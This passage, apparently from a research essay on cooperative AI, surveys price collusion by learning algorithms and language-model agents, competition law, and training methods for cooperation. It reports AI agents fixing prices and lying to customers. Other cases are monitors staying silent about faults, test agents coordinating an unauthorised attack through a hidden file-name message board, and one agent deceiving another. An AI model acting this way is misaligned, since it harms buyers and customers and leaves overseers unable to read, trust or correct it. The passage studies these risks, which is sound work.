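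Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

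None of these is a treaty, and none gives either side a way to inspect the other's systems. They also don't specify how much time or what other information the person must have. An official who approves a machine's recommendation in 30 seconds could satisfy the wording without providing much of a check.

The promises concern nuclear weapons, but a war between nuclear powers could start with drones, missiles or cyberattacks. Missile defences can't wait for a person to approve every shot. A rule could let them intercept incoming missiles automatically but require human approval for any attack on the launch site. This would create a pause before retaliation, though each government would still need some reason to believe its rival was following the same rule.

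## When cooperation between AI systems is itself the harm

The strongest challenge to the case for cooperation is that some settings are safe only because the agents in them don't cooperate. Shoppers get low prices because sellers compete. An auction works because bidders don't agree to bid low, and a reviewer is useful only if it doesn't cover for the agent whose work it checks. Colluding agents do damage by coordinating successfully, unlike the trading programs in the 2010 crash, which reacted badly to one another.

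Most of the evidence comes from pricing, where economists can measure the harm in money. In tacit collusion, sellers never discuss prices, but each keeps its own high because it expects the others to cut theirs in response to any cut. Buyers pay the same whether the collusion is tacit or explicit. High prices alone don't prove either kind, since sellers may have misjudged what buyers will pay.

### How patient the sellers must be

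Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and have the same unit cost. If all charge the price a monopolist would choose, they earn a total profit of *M* each period and split it equally. A seller that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost all of *M* for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no seller makes a profit again.

Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next period counts as 90 now, and 100 the period after that counts as 81. Keeping the price high is then worth

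(M/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)).

Undercutting is worth *M*. Keeping the price high is worth at least as much if n(1 − δ) is at most 1, that is, if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. The table shows the result when *M* is 120.

| Sellers | Profit per period at the high price | Profit from undercutting once | Lowest δ that sustains the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 2/3 |
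| 8 | 15 | 120 | 7/8 |

Collusion is harder with more sellers because each gets a smaller share of the profits from colluding, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. Faster pricing makes collusion easier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that a seller has little time to profit from a price cut if rivals' software detects it and responds quickly.

If a seller values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, it values tomorrow's profit at about 99.97% of today's. Under the formula, a high price could last with up to ten such sellers if they could change prices only once a year, and the limit rises to more than 3,000 if they can change prices daily.

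Few real sellers are therefore too impatient to collude. The practical obstacles are settling on a common price without talking, noticing when other sellers cut their prices, and keeping new competitors out. Charging no more than cost is also an equilibrium, because a seller gains nothing by raising its price alone. The formula shows when a high price can last, but not whether agents will reach one.

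### Algorithms that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple algorithms would learn to collude on prices. Each algorithm used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table estimating the profit from each action in each situation. An action was the seller's next price, and a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

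After every period, each algorithm adjusted one entry, using the profit it had just earned and its best estimate of future profit. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less as time passed. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the algorithms captured:

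Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit in the competitive equilibrium, and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. If each seller would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, sellers that earn 18 each have captured 80% of the gap. The algorithms captured 85% of the gap on average when there were two of them, 64% when there were three, and 56% when there were four.

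The researchers then tested whether the algorithms punished price cuts. Once prices had settled, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned policies. The other algorithm lowered its price in the next period, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

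After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period. This makes sense as punishment, but it would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a stable level.

High prices also mostly disappeared when punishment couldn't work. Because the products in this market differ slightly, two sellers using permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least about 0.4. With δ at 0.35, the algorithms captured only 16% of the gap, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from rounding to the nearest allowed price. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also gained little.

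The main weakness is that the algorithms were slow to settle. With a moderate amount of experimentation, they took an average of 850,000 periods. If they set one price a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, and at one a minute it would take about 19 months. Prices began to rise much sooner, but in a real market, costs and competitors would keep changing while the algorithms learned.

### Petrol stations in Germany

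German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, which gives researchers detailed records and lets pricing software monitor rivals. AI-based pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, but only if the station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

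Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, put the average increase in margins at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre costing €1.50, a 40% higher margin would add 3.2 cents to the price.

The pattern suggests weaker competition. If the software had helped only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, but they did not. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

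The study is limited as causal evidence, partly because the researchers couldn't observe which stations had bought the software. Instead, they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the time the software became available.

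Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to indicate whether its headquarters supported it. This isolates the software's effect only if headquarters didn't change anything else that affected margins at the same time, such as the brand's general pricing policy. The estimated effect also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported margin increases of 9% overall and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted.

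Even if the software did raise margins, it may not have learned to collude by itself. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Rival stations that buy the same product may charge similar prices because of how the vendor designed it. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

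### Language models reach high prices quickly

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and could leave itself notes for the next period. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say whether the competitor was a computer.

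The agents settled above the competitive price under both versions of the instructions. Those given repeated reminders that profit was the goal earned close to monopoly profits. Those encouraged to try riskier experiments, and reminded that a lower price usually sells more, charged less. A shop owner could easily write the first version without intending to fix prices.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by a similar amount. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. Concern about a price war in the agents' plans therefore seems to be part of the reason prices stayed high.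 The researchers report that their main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight sellers that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. For tacit collusion among eight sellers to last under the threat of permanent punishment, each must value the next period's profit at least 7/8 as much as current profit. Talking helps with a separate problem, choosing the price.

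In a separate version, the agents couldn't communicate directly, but they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion. The evidence is weaker than for the agreed minimums, because equal prices alone don't prove collusion and Anthropic doesn't report how far these prices were above the wholesale cost. It also doesn't say how many runs it made.

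### Markets with several models

Rival shops may use different models, which could make it harder for them to settle on a price. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* with four sellers and small, cheap models from four companies, run with little or no reasoning. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

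| Sellers | Share of the profit gap captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT agents | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 92% | 2.08 |
| One agent of each kind | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its agents charged so much that many buyers bought nothing, which hurt both sides. A regulator that looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

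Mixing models didn't reliably prevent high prices. The market with all four models came close to the competitive outcome, but its difference from the single-model markets was statistically significant only before correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini and Claude together captured more of the gap than either did alone. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle on high prices, which the other agents could match or slightly undercut.

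### Slow, fragile or an artefact

Some critics argue that what looks like learned collusion is often only bad learning. Lee cites Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, who showed that algorithms can get stuck at high prices because they haven't experimented enough. A seller might try a low price once, when its rival happens to be charging even less, and earn little. If it never tries again, it won't discover that undercutting usually pays, and its price will stay high without any threat of punishment. Lee also cites Asker and colleagues, who found that prices can depend on whether an algorithm learns only from what it earned or also from what it would have earned at other prices.

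In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, profits tended to be higher when the algorithms experimented more, at least up to a point. With extensive experimentation, about half of the sessions ended in an equilibrium, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%. These results, together with those from the forced price cuts, make bad learning an unlikely explanation for most of the effect.

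The criticism is stronger for Lee's language models. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. When the others charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and these agents would often not have lowered their prices in response. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, which a successful cartel wouldn't do.

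These high prices may be fragile, since a firm with better software could take customers. Fish and colleagues note that earlier learning algorithms faced a similar objection, because competitors could exploit them easily. Calvano's algorithms were more robust once trained. They still captured 80% of the gap when demand varied moderately at random, and 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

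Buyers can also lose without any collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that all firms can charge more if just one has faster pricing technology. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if it knows that a fast rival will respond at once. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), however, models algorithms that set advertising bids as well as prices, and finds that both sellers and consumers can benefit. This could happen if sellers stop outbidding one another for advertising and pass on some of the savings.

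The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without anyone telling them to. Calvano and colleagues provide good evidence of real tacit collusion between simple algorithms, and Anthropic's agents with a private channel colluded explicitly. It is less clear how often language models use punishment to keep prices high, or whether a determined competitor would bring those prices down.

### What competition law can reach

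Competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers. Software agents that agree on minimum prices in a private channel at least produce the kind of evidence investigators look for. Tacit collusion is much harder for the law to address because it involves no explicit agreement. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that independently adopts pricing software wouldn't break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result.

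This focus on communication made sense when people set prices. High prices alone don't easily prove collusion, and a court can't inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. With software, a regulator could test the rule directly. Clark and Ershov suggest running algorithms through simulated markets before firms use them and flagging those that respond to price cuts in ways that sustain high prices. The forced price cuts in Calvano's experiment are a test of this kind.

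Such a test would be harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour can change with a few words in its instructions. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. They cite Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

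Courts may find it easier to act when competitors use the same vendor. In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, sellers coordinate through a third party instead of talking to each other. Clark and Ershov report that plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, claiming that its rent-recommendation software let landlords coordinate. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, lists similar concerns about hotels, health insurance, potatoes, pork and poultry. These cases concern shared software and data, so they provide little evidence about independent agents that learn to collude.

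It is also unclear which seller should be liable. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents pushed prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that undercut them slightly. A rule that punished the first seller to raise prices would miss the sellers that profited most.

Another approach is to regulate pricing itself. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law can't fix harms that arise without collusion, and proposes rules on when and how firms set prices. Limiting how often prices can change would let a firm that undercuts its rivals keep its gains for longer. But by the earlier formula, sellers that value next year's profit at 90% of this year's could sustain a high price in a market of more than 100 firms even if they changed prices only once a month. So such a limit would slow automatic matching but do less to remove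 the reason to collude.

### Collusion outside markets

Oversight, like pricing, depends on agents staying independent, because developers often use one AI system to check another. Monitors that are copies of one model may miss the same faults by accident, but monitors can also agree with the agent to stay silent about the faults they find, and adding more monitors that collude in this way doesn't help.

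Two agents that review each other's work could collude without discussing it. Each could approve the other's faulty work as long as the other did the same, and start reporting faults if the other did. This has the same structure as tacit collusion on prices, but the people harmed would be those who rely on the reviews instead of buyers.

According to Anderson, OpenAI researchers revealed in August 2026 that the company's test agents had coordinated without permission in an attack on another company.

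Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family, so that the same circumstances are less likely to make both misbehave. That is sensible, but Lee's results are a reason not to rely on it alone, because agents from two companies sometimes kept prices higher together than agents from one company did.

### Does teaching cooperation teach collusion?

These findings lead to the *dual-use* objection, which is that the skills that help agents cooperate also help them collude. The 2020 agenda for cooperative AI listed understanding, communication, commitments and institutions as the capabilities to build. A cartel needs all four, because its members have to predict one another's reactions, agree on a price, make their threats believable and catch anyone who cheats.

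The prisoner's dilemma shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a developer trains agents to cooperate with partners that cooperate and to punish those that don't. The agents will each book only one table when they work as assistants that book restaurants, but they will also keep prices high when they manage two competing shops, because both situations have the same payoff structure.

None of the pricing experiments trained agents to cooperate and then measured whether they colluded more, so the size of this effect is unknown. But leaving cooperation out of training wouldn't prevent collusion. Calvano's algorithms had no cooperative training and learned to collude when trained on their own profits. Agents without cooperative skills could still fix prices, and could also fail to cooperate when people need them to, such as by blocking an ambulance.

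The skills needed for useful and harmful cooperation also overlap only in part. Two robotaxis meeting at a narrow gap need to coordinate once, as strangers and without threats. Tacit collusion usually requires repeated dealings with the same rivals and a readiness to punish them. Training an agent for the first situation may do little to prepare it for the second. Skills such as negotiating and making binding promises carry over more, because they are useful in almost any deal, including a harmful one.

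### Counting the people outside the deal

Supporters of cooperative AI can reply that they want agents that also consider the people their cooperation affects, not agents that cooperate with just anyone for any purpose. Such an agent would share a road with its rivals but refuse to fix prices with them, because buyers would lose more than the sellers gained.

In Lee's market, an agent that cares about the sellers' total profit needs more than a little concern for outsiders to reject the monopoly price. Under Lee's demand formula, moving all four sellers from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises their combined profit by about 0.48 per period, while buyers lose about 0.66. The agent will still prefer the monopoly price if it counts each unit that buyers lose as less than about 0.73 of a unit of profit.

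An agent with full concern for outsiders would value buyers and sellers equally. It would want every seller to charge no more than cost, which would leave its own shop without a profit, so no shop owner would choose it. People want a seller's agent to pursue profit within limits, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give outsiders. The right amount is different for a shop, a hospital and a charity.

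It is also hard to say who counts as an outsider, because competition harms people too. If one of four sellers at the monopoly price cuts its price to 1.50, it gains about 0.14 and buyers gain about 0.23, but the three rivals together lose about 0.37. These effects almost exactly cancel, so an agent that weighed everyone equally would have hardly any reason to make the first cut, and an agent with a simple rule against harming third parties couldn't make it. Yet that cut is how competition begins, and its benefit to buyers grows as the other sellers respond.

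Even agents with a well-chosen goal may lack the information they need to pursue it. Lee's sellers saw prices and their own sales and profits, but they had no measure of what buyers lost and didn't know the demand formula needed to calculate it. Companies also have little reason to provide this information if it would lead their agents to earn less.

A more modest solution is to forbid specific kinds of cooperation, as competition law does for people. A rule against discussing prices is much easier to write than a formula for everyone's interests. But just telling AI systems to follow such a rule may not work. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market in which sellers can collude by dividing the products among themselves. According to Lee, they found that telling agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

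People can also limit what agents can say to each other. Robotaxi companies that compete on fares might still need a radio link so their cars can settle which one backs up. A link that carried only positions and planned movements would let the cars coordinate without letting them negotiate prices over it. This limit wouldn't stop tacit collusion, because each company could still see what the others charge.

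## Training agents to cooperate

Rules and restricted channels work only against harms that somebody foresaw. Training could give agents cooperative habits that also work in unforeseen situations, which is the hope behind premise 5 of the argument for cooperative AI. When Hammond and colleagues reviewed such training in early 2025, it had worked mainly on simple agents in simple games. Researchers have since applied some of the methods to language models.

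Training an agent to cooperate with everyone is fairly easy, but others can then take advantage of such an agent. Training one to cooperate with willing partners, including strangers, and protect itself from the rest is harder.

### Why selfish learners drift to defection

When the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, cooperation can be an equilibrium. An agent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so a partner that defects is punished in the next round. But agents that learn only from their own rewards often fail to find this equilibrium.

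*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Whatever its partner does, an agent gains 1 point in the current round by defecting, but it gets 2 points more when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects.

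Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *a* after the agent cooperates and with probability *b* after it defects. By cooperating now, the agent gives up 1 point this round and gains 2(*a* − *b*) points on average in the next. In the experiment, next round's points count 0.96 times as much as this round's, so cooperating earns the agent more than defecting only if the partner is at least about 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects.

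Untrained partners rarely respond that strongly. If *a* and *b* were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the difference would be large enough only about 11% of the time. Otherwise, an agent that adjusts its policy to raise its own score learns to defect. Its partner learns in the same way, and once both mostly defect, they rarely reach a situation in which reciprocity would raise their scores. In 50 training runs, these agents averaged −1.98 per round, almost as bad as constant defection.

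This drift is common but not inevitable. Calvano's pricing algorithms also learned only from their own profits, yet they came to punish price cuts.

Language models learn cooperative habits from human writing, but further training can remove them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's scores started above the level of mutual defection and fell to it. In a game about dividing items, the agents learned to claim the maximum amount of every item, even those their partner valued more.

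Ordinary training may also make models less cooperative. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with later versions that developers had trained to follow instructions and behave well. Models generally cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, and in six of the seven families this decline was steeper after the additional training. A model that looks cooperative in a single decision might therefore become less so over many rounds.

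### Shaping what the partner learns

A selfish learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too. Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, corrects this. Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V1 and V2 be the total reward each can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts θ1 to raise V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA agent adjusts θ1 to raise

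V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇V2(θ1, θ2)).

Here ∇V2 is the change in θ2 that would raise the partner's reward fastest, and η sets the step size. The formula gives the agent's reward after its partner has learned a little more. Because ∇V2 depends on θ1, the agent can influence what its partner learns. It adjusts its policy so that changes that benefit the partner also benefit the agent.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent benefits if its partner learns to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates or always defects gives its partner no incentive to do so. But if the agent's probability of cooperating is more than 0.52 higher after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, the partner gets more reward by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate more. LOLA therefore favors reciprocity, even though it trains the agent only to maximize its own reward.

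Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and learned behaviour consistent with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the formula from sample games, the figures were −1.17 and 66.4%. Foerster and colleagues also tested a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took any coin they could reach.

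A selfish developer would have a reason to use LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent scored −1.28, compared with −1.99 for a second ordinary learner. The ordinary learner also did better against LOLA than against another ordinary learner, scoring −1.54. An opponent that anticipated LOLA's learning couldn't exploit it, and both sides ended up slightly worse off. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA through a broader search for weaknesses.

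*COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. Each then expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA also needs to know the partner's parameters. When agents had to estimate these from behaviour, they took coins of their own colour only about 60% of the time. The method is also impractical for language models, because the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

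### Penalties for inequality

Another approach changes the reward itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use to explain why people share and punish. If agent *i* earns r_i in a group of *N*, its reward for training purposes is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

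where the sums run over all the other agents. The number α sets the penalty for earning less than others, a rough model of envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, a rough model of guilt. Suppose one of five agents earns 10 and the others earn 6. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the leader's reward falls to 9.8 and each of the others' falls to 1. In the experiments, the formula used a running total of recent earnings, because agents don't all earn at the same moment.

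The researchers tried the penalties in two games with groups of five agents. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. The guilt penalty solved this problem, and two agents in each group learned to do most of the cleaning. The envy penalty didn't help, because punishing an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean.

In *Harvest*, apples never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. Envy worked much better than guilt here, and one envious agent in five was enough to protect the orchard by fining agents that took too much. Each fine deducted 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from the target. The group harvested sustainably but lost a large part of its earnings to fines.

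The penalties seem to work because they arrive quickly. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, so agents have trouble connecting the two. The penalty comes as soon as one agent gets ahead, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, it no longer helped.

The right penalty depended on the game, so an agent trained with one penalty might do badly in a different game. Guilt also worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish partners can easily exploit guilty agents. This is a serious weakness when the partners come from other companies, because a developer cannot add guilt to a competitor's agent.

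### Payments and binding agreements

Selfish agents can also cooperate if an agreement makes cooperation in their own interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the agents sign a contract under which a lone defector gives its partner 1.5, each of them gets 1.5 in that case, so an agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

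| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If a contract between two agents makes them pay enough for defecting, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither has to pay when both cooperate. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a general version of this. If agents can see everything that happens in a game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible maximizes the group's total reward.

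A *mediator* can achieve something similar without payments. Each agent may let the mediator choose its action, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both use it, and defects for an agent that uses it alone. If B uses the mediator, A gets 2 by also using it and 1 by defecting independently. If B defects independently, A gets 1 either way, so A risks nothing by using the mediator.

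Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas, with every model playing every other. Without help, all of them defected. Contracts and mediators worked best at getting them to cooperate. Repeating the game helped much less when partners varied, which is a problem for agents that mostly deal with strangers. Simulated competition, in which more successful models became more common, increased cooperation when these arrangements were in place.

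These results involved no special training, so they don't require every developer to make its agents considerate, but someone has to be able to see what the agents did and enforce the payment or run the mediator. An online marketplace could do this, but two robotaxis that meet in a narrow street may have nobody to enforce a deal. Such arrangements also raise the dual-use problem, since a binding contract can hold a cartel together.

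### Teaching language models to reciprocate

The simplest way to make a language model cooperate is to train it to be kinder. *Social Priors* (2026) tests such models in a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send a partner, who may return some of it. The model OLMo sent a stranger $3.40 after prosocial training, compared with $2.30 before it and $1.10 after antisocial training.

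Being prosocial made the models easier to exploit. When the record showed that the partner had exploited them in three exchanges, the prosocial models sent nothing. When it showed ten such exchanges, they sent $4.30, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where ethical constraints could encourage cooperation but also make models more vulnerable to selfish agents.

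Piche and colleagues wanted to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. They adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method descended from LOLA that needs less compute. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment also considers the partner's advantage, weighted by how well the agent has done recently.

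Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the method scores the action at about −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 and makes it more likely. If they add up to −2, the score is about −1 − 2 × 1 = −3 and the action becomes less likely. These calculations leave out discounting and a factor that sets the strength of the effect. The agent learns to help its partner when its own recent results have been better than expected, and to stop helping when they have been worse.

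The most demanding test was *Trust-and-Split*. In each round, two agents each privately receive a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Both do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let the one who values the coins more take them. The table shows average scores per round for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Greedy" agents learned from their own scores, and "generous" agents learned from the players' combined score.

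| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocal agents, trained with Advantage Alignment, got much of the gain from cooperation and lost little to greedy partners, but they took some advantage of generous ones. In the game where agents divide items without exchanging messages, the reciprocal agents reached about 86% of the best possible joint score.

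Piche and colleagues also froze the reciprocal agents and trained new agents to score as highly as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this.

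These are good results for small games, but the method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output. All the games had only two players, and training required access to both agents' rewards, which competitors would be reluctant to share.

The tests also covered only the games the agents had trained on, so they don't show whether an agent that learned to share coins would share a computing budget. Reciprocal agents did well against greedy and generous agents they hadn't trained with, but the only other reciprocal agents they played came from the same training run. Reciprocal agents from separate runs might signal or punish in different ways.

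Methods for shaping how a partner learns can also be used selfishly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents could steer a partner's learning toward mutual benefit in some games and toward their own advantage in others.

### Partners the agent has never met

Training with varied partners may help agents deal with unfamiliar ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, and had to work out from its partner's moves which kind it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew in advance who their partner was.

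Playing many different partners teaches an agent to adapt during a game, which lets a partner extort it. The extorting partner rewards the agent just enough to keep it cooperating and takes a larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both learn to cooperate. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately. A new agent learned to extort an adaptive agent that was no longer being trained, and two extorting agents that trained together became more cooperative.

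The method needs no special formula, and the researchers suggest that it could suit large models, which already adapt to what they see. But they tested it on only one game and on networks far smaller than a language model. The adaptive agent that didn't keep learning could also be exploited, and a deployed model is in the same position once its training has finished.

Evidence from language models suggests that cooperation often carries over poorly to new situations. The Concordia contest tested language model agents in social dilemmas described in ordinary language. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports that few of them did well across different kinds of situation, and argues that they had only read about cooperative strategies and never learned them through play. The paper recommends using existing multi-agent training systems on mixed-motive games, because agents that share one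 reward are never tempted to defect.

Companies may also overestimate how cooperative their models are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 16 models treated copies of themselves and other models. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with their copies, or less. Training a whole team together doesn't solve this, because agents on a network often have different owners and no fixed team (*Large Language Models over Networks*, 2026). Other-play and shared written principles address part of the problem, but they were designed for agents with a common goal.

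### What training together can teach by accident

AI companies already train some agents to work with others, mainly to complete large tasks. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that each method of this training has its own hazards.

**Fully cooperative training** rewards agents for the group's success, for example when one agent directs several subagents. This can make agents too willing to follow others. The OpenAI test agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, used file names to set up a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in this deference. The explanation is still tentative, partly because OpenAI had switched off monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test. Anderson also warns that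 agents trained to communicate in few words may develop messages people can't easily read.

**Relative-performance training** gives more reward to the agents that seem to have contributed most. An agent can then gain by exaggerating its own work or letting others do the hard parts. If agents can see one another's code, they may also hide their methods to keep others from getting the credit. Anderson offers these as predictions, not findings.

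**Competitive training** rewards agents for beating rivals. Anderson's main example is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused refunds until Anthropic left out the training it believed was responsible. The improvement supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, since successive models usually differ in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the cause was training on business tasks or training to resist hostile agents.

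Reciprocal agents are useful because they resist exploitation. Piche's agents learned to withdraw cooperation from greedy partners and resume it when the partners improved. Claude's training seems to have produced a broader resistance, which also harmed customers. Anderson adds that agents under pressure to resist others may hold too firmly to their current goal and become harder for people to correct.

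Adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour may not stop agents from lying. If lying still helps an agent win, training can reward lies that the second model doesn't detect. Changing the contest so that agents gain no advantage from lying would be safer, although designers would first have to find out which lies help them.

### Who would pay for it

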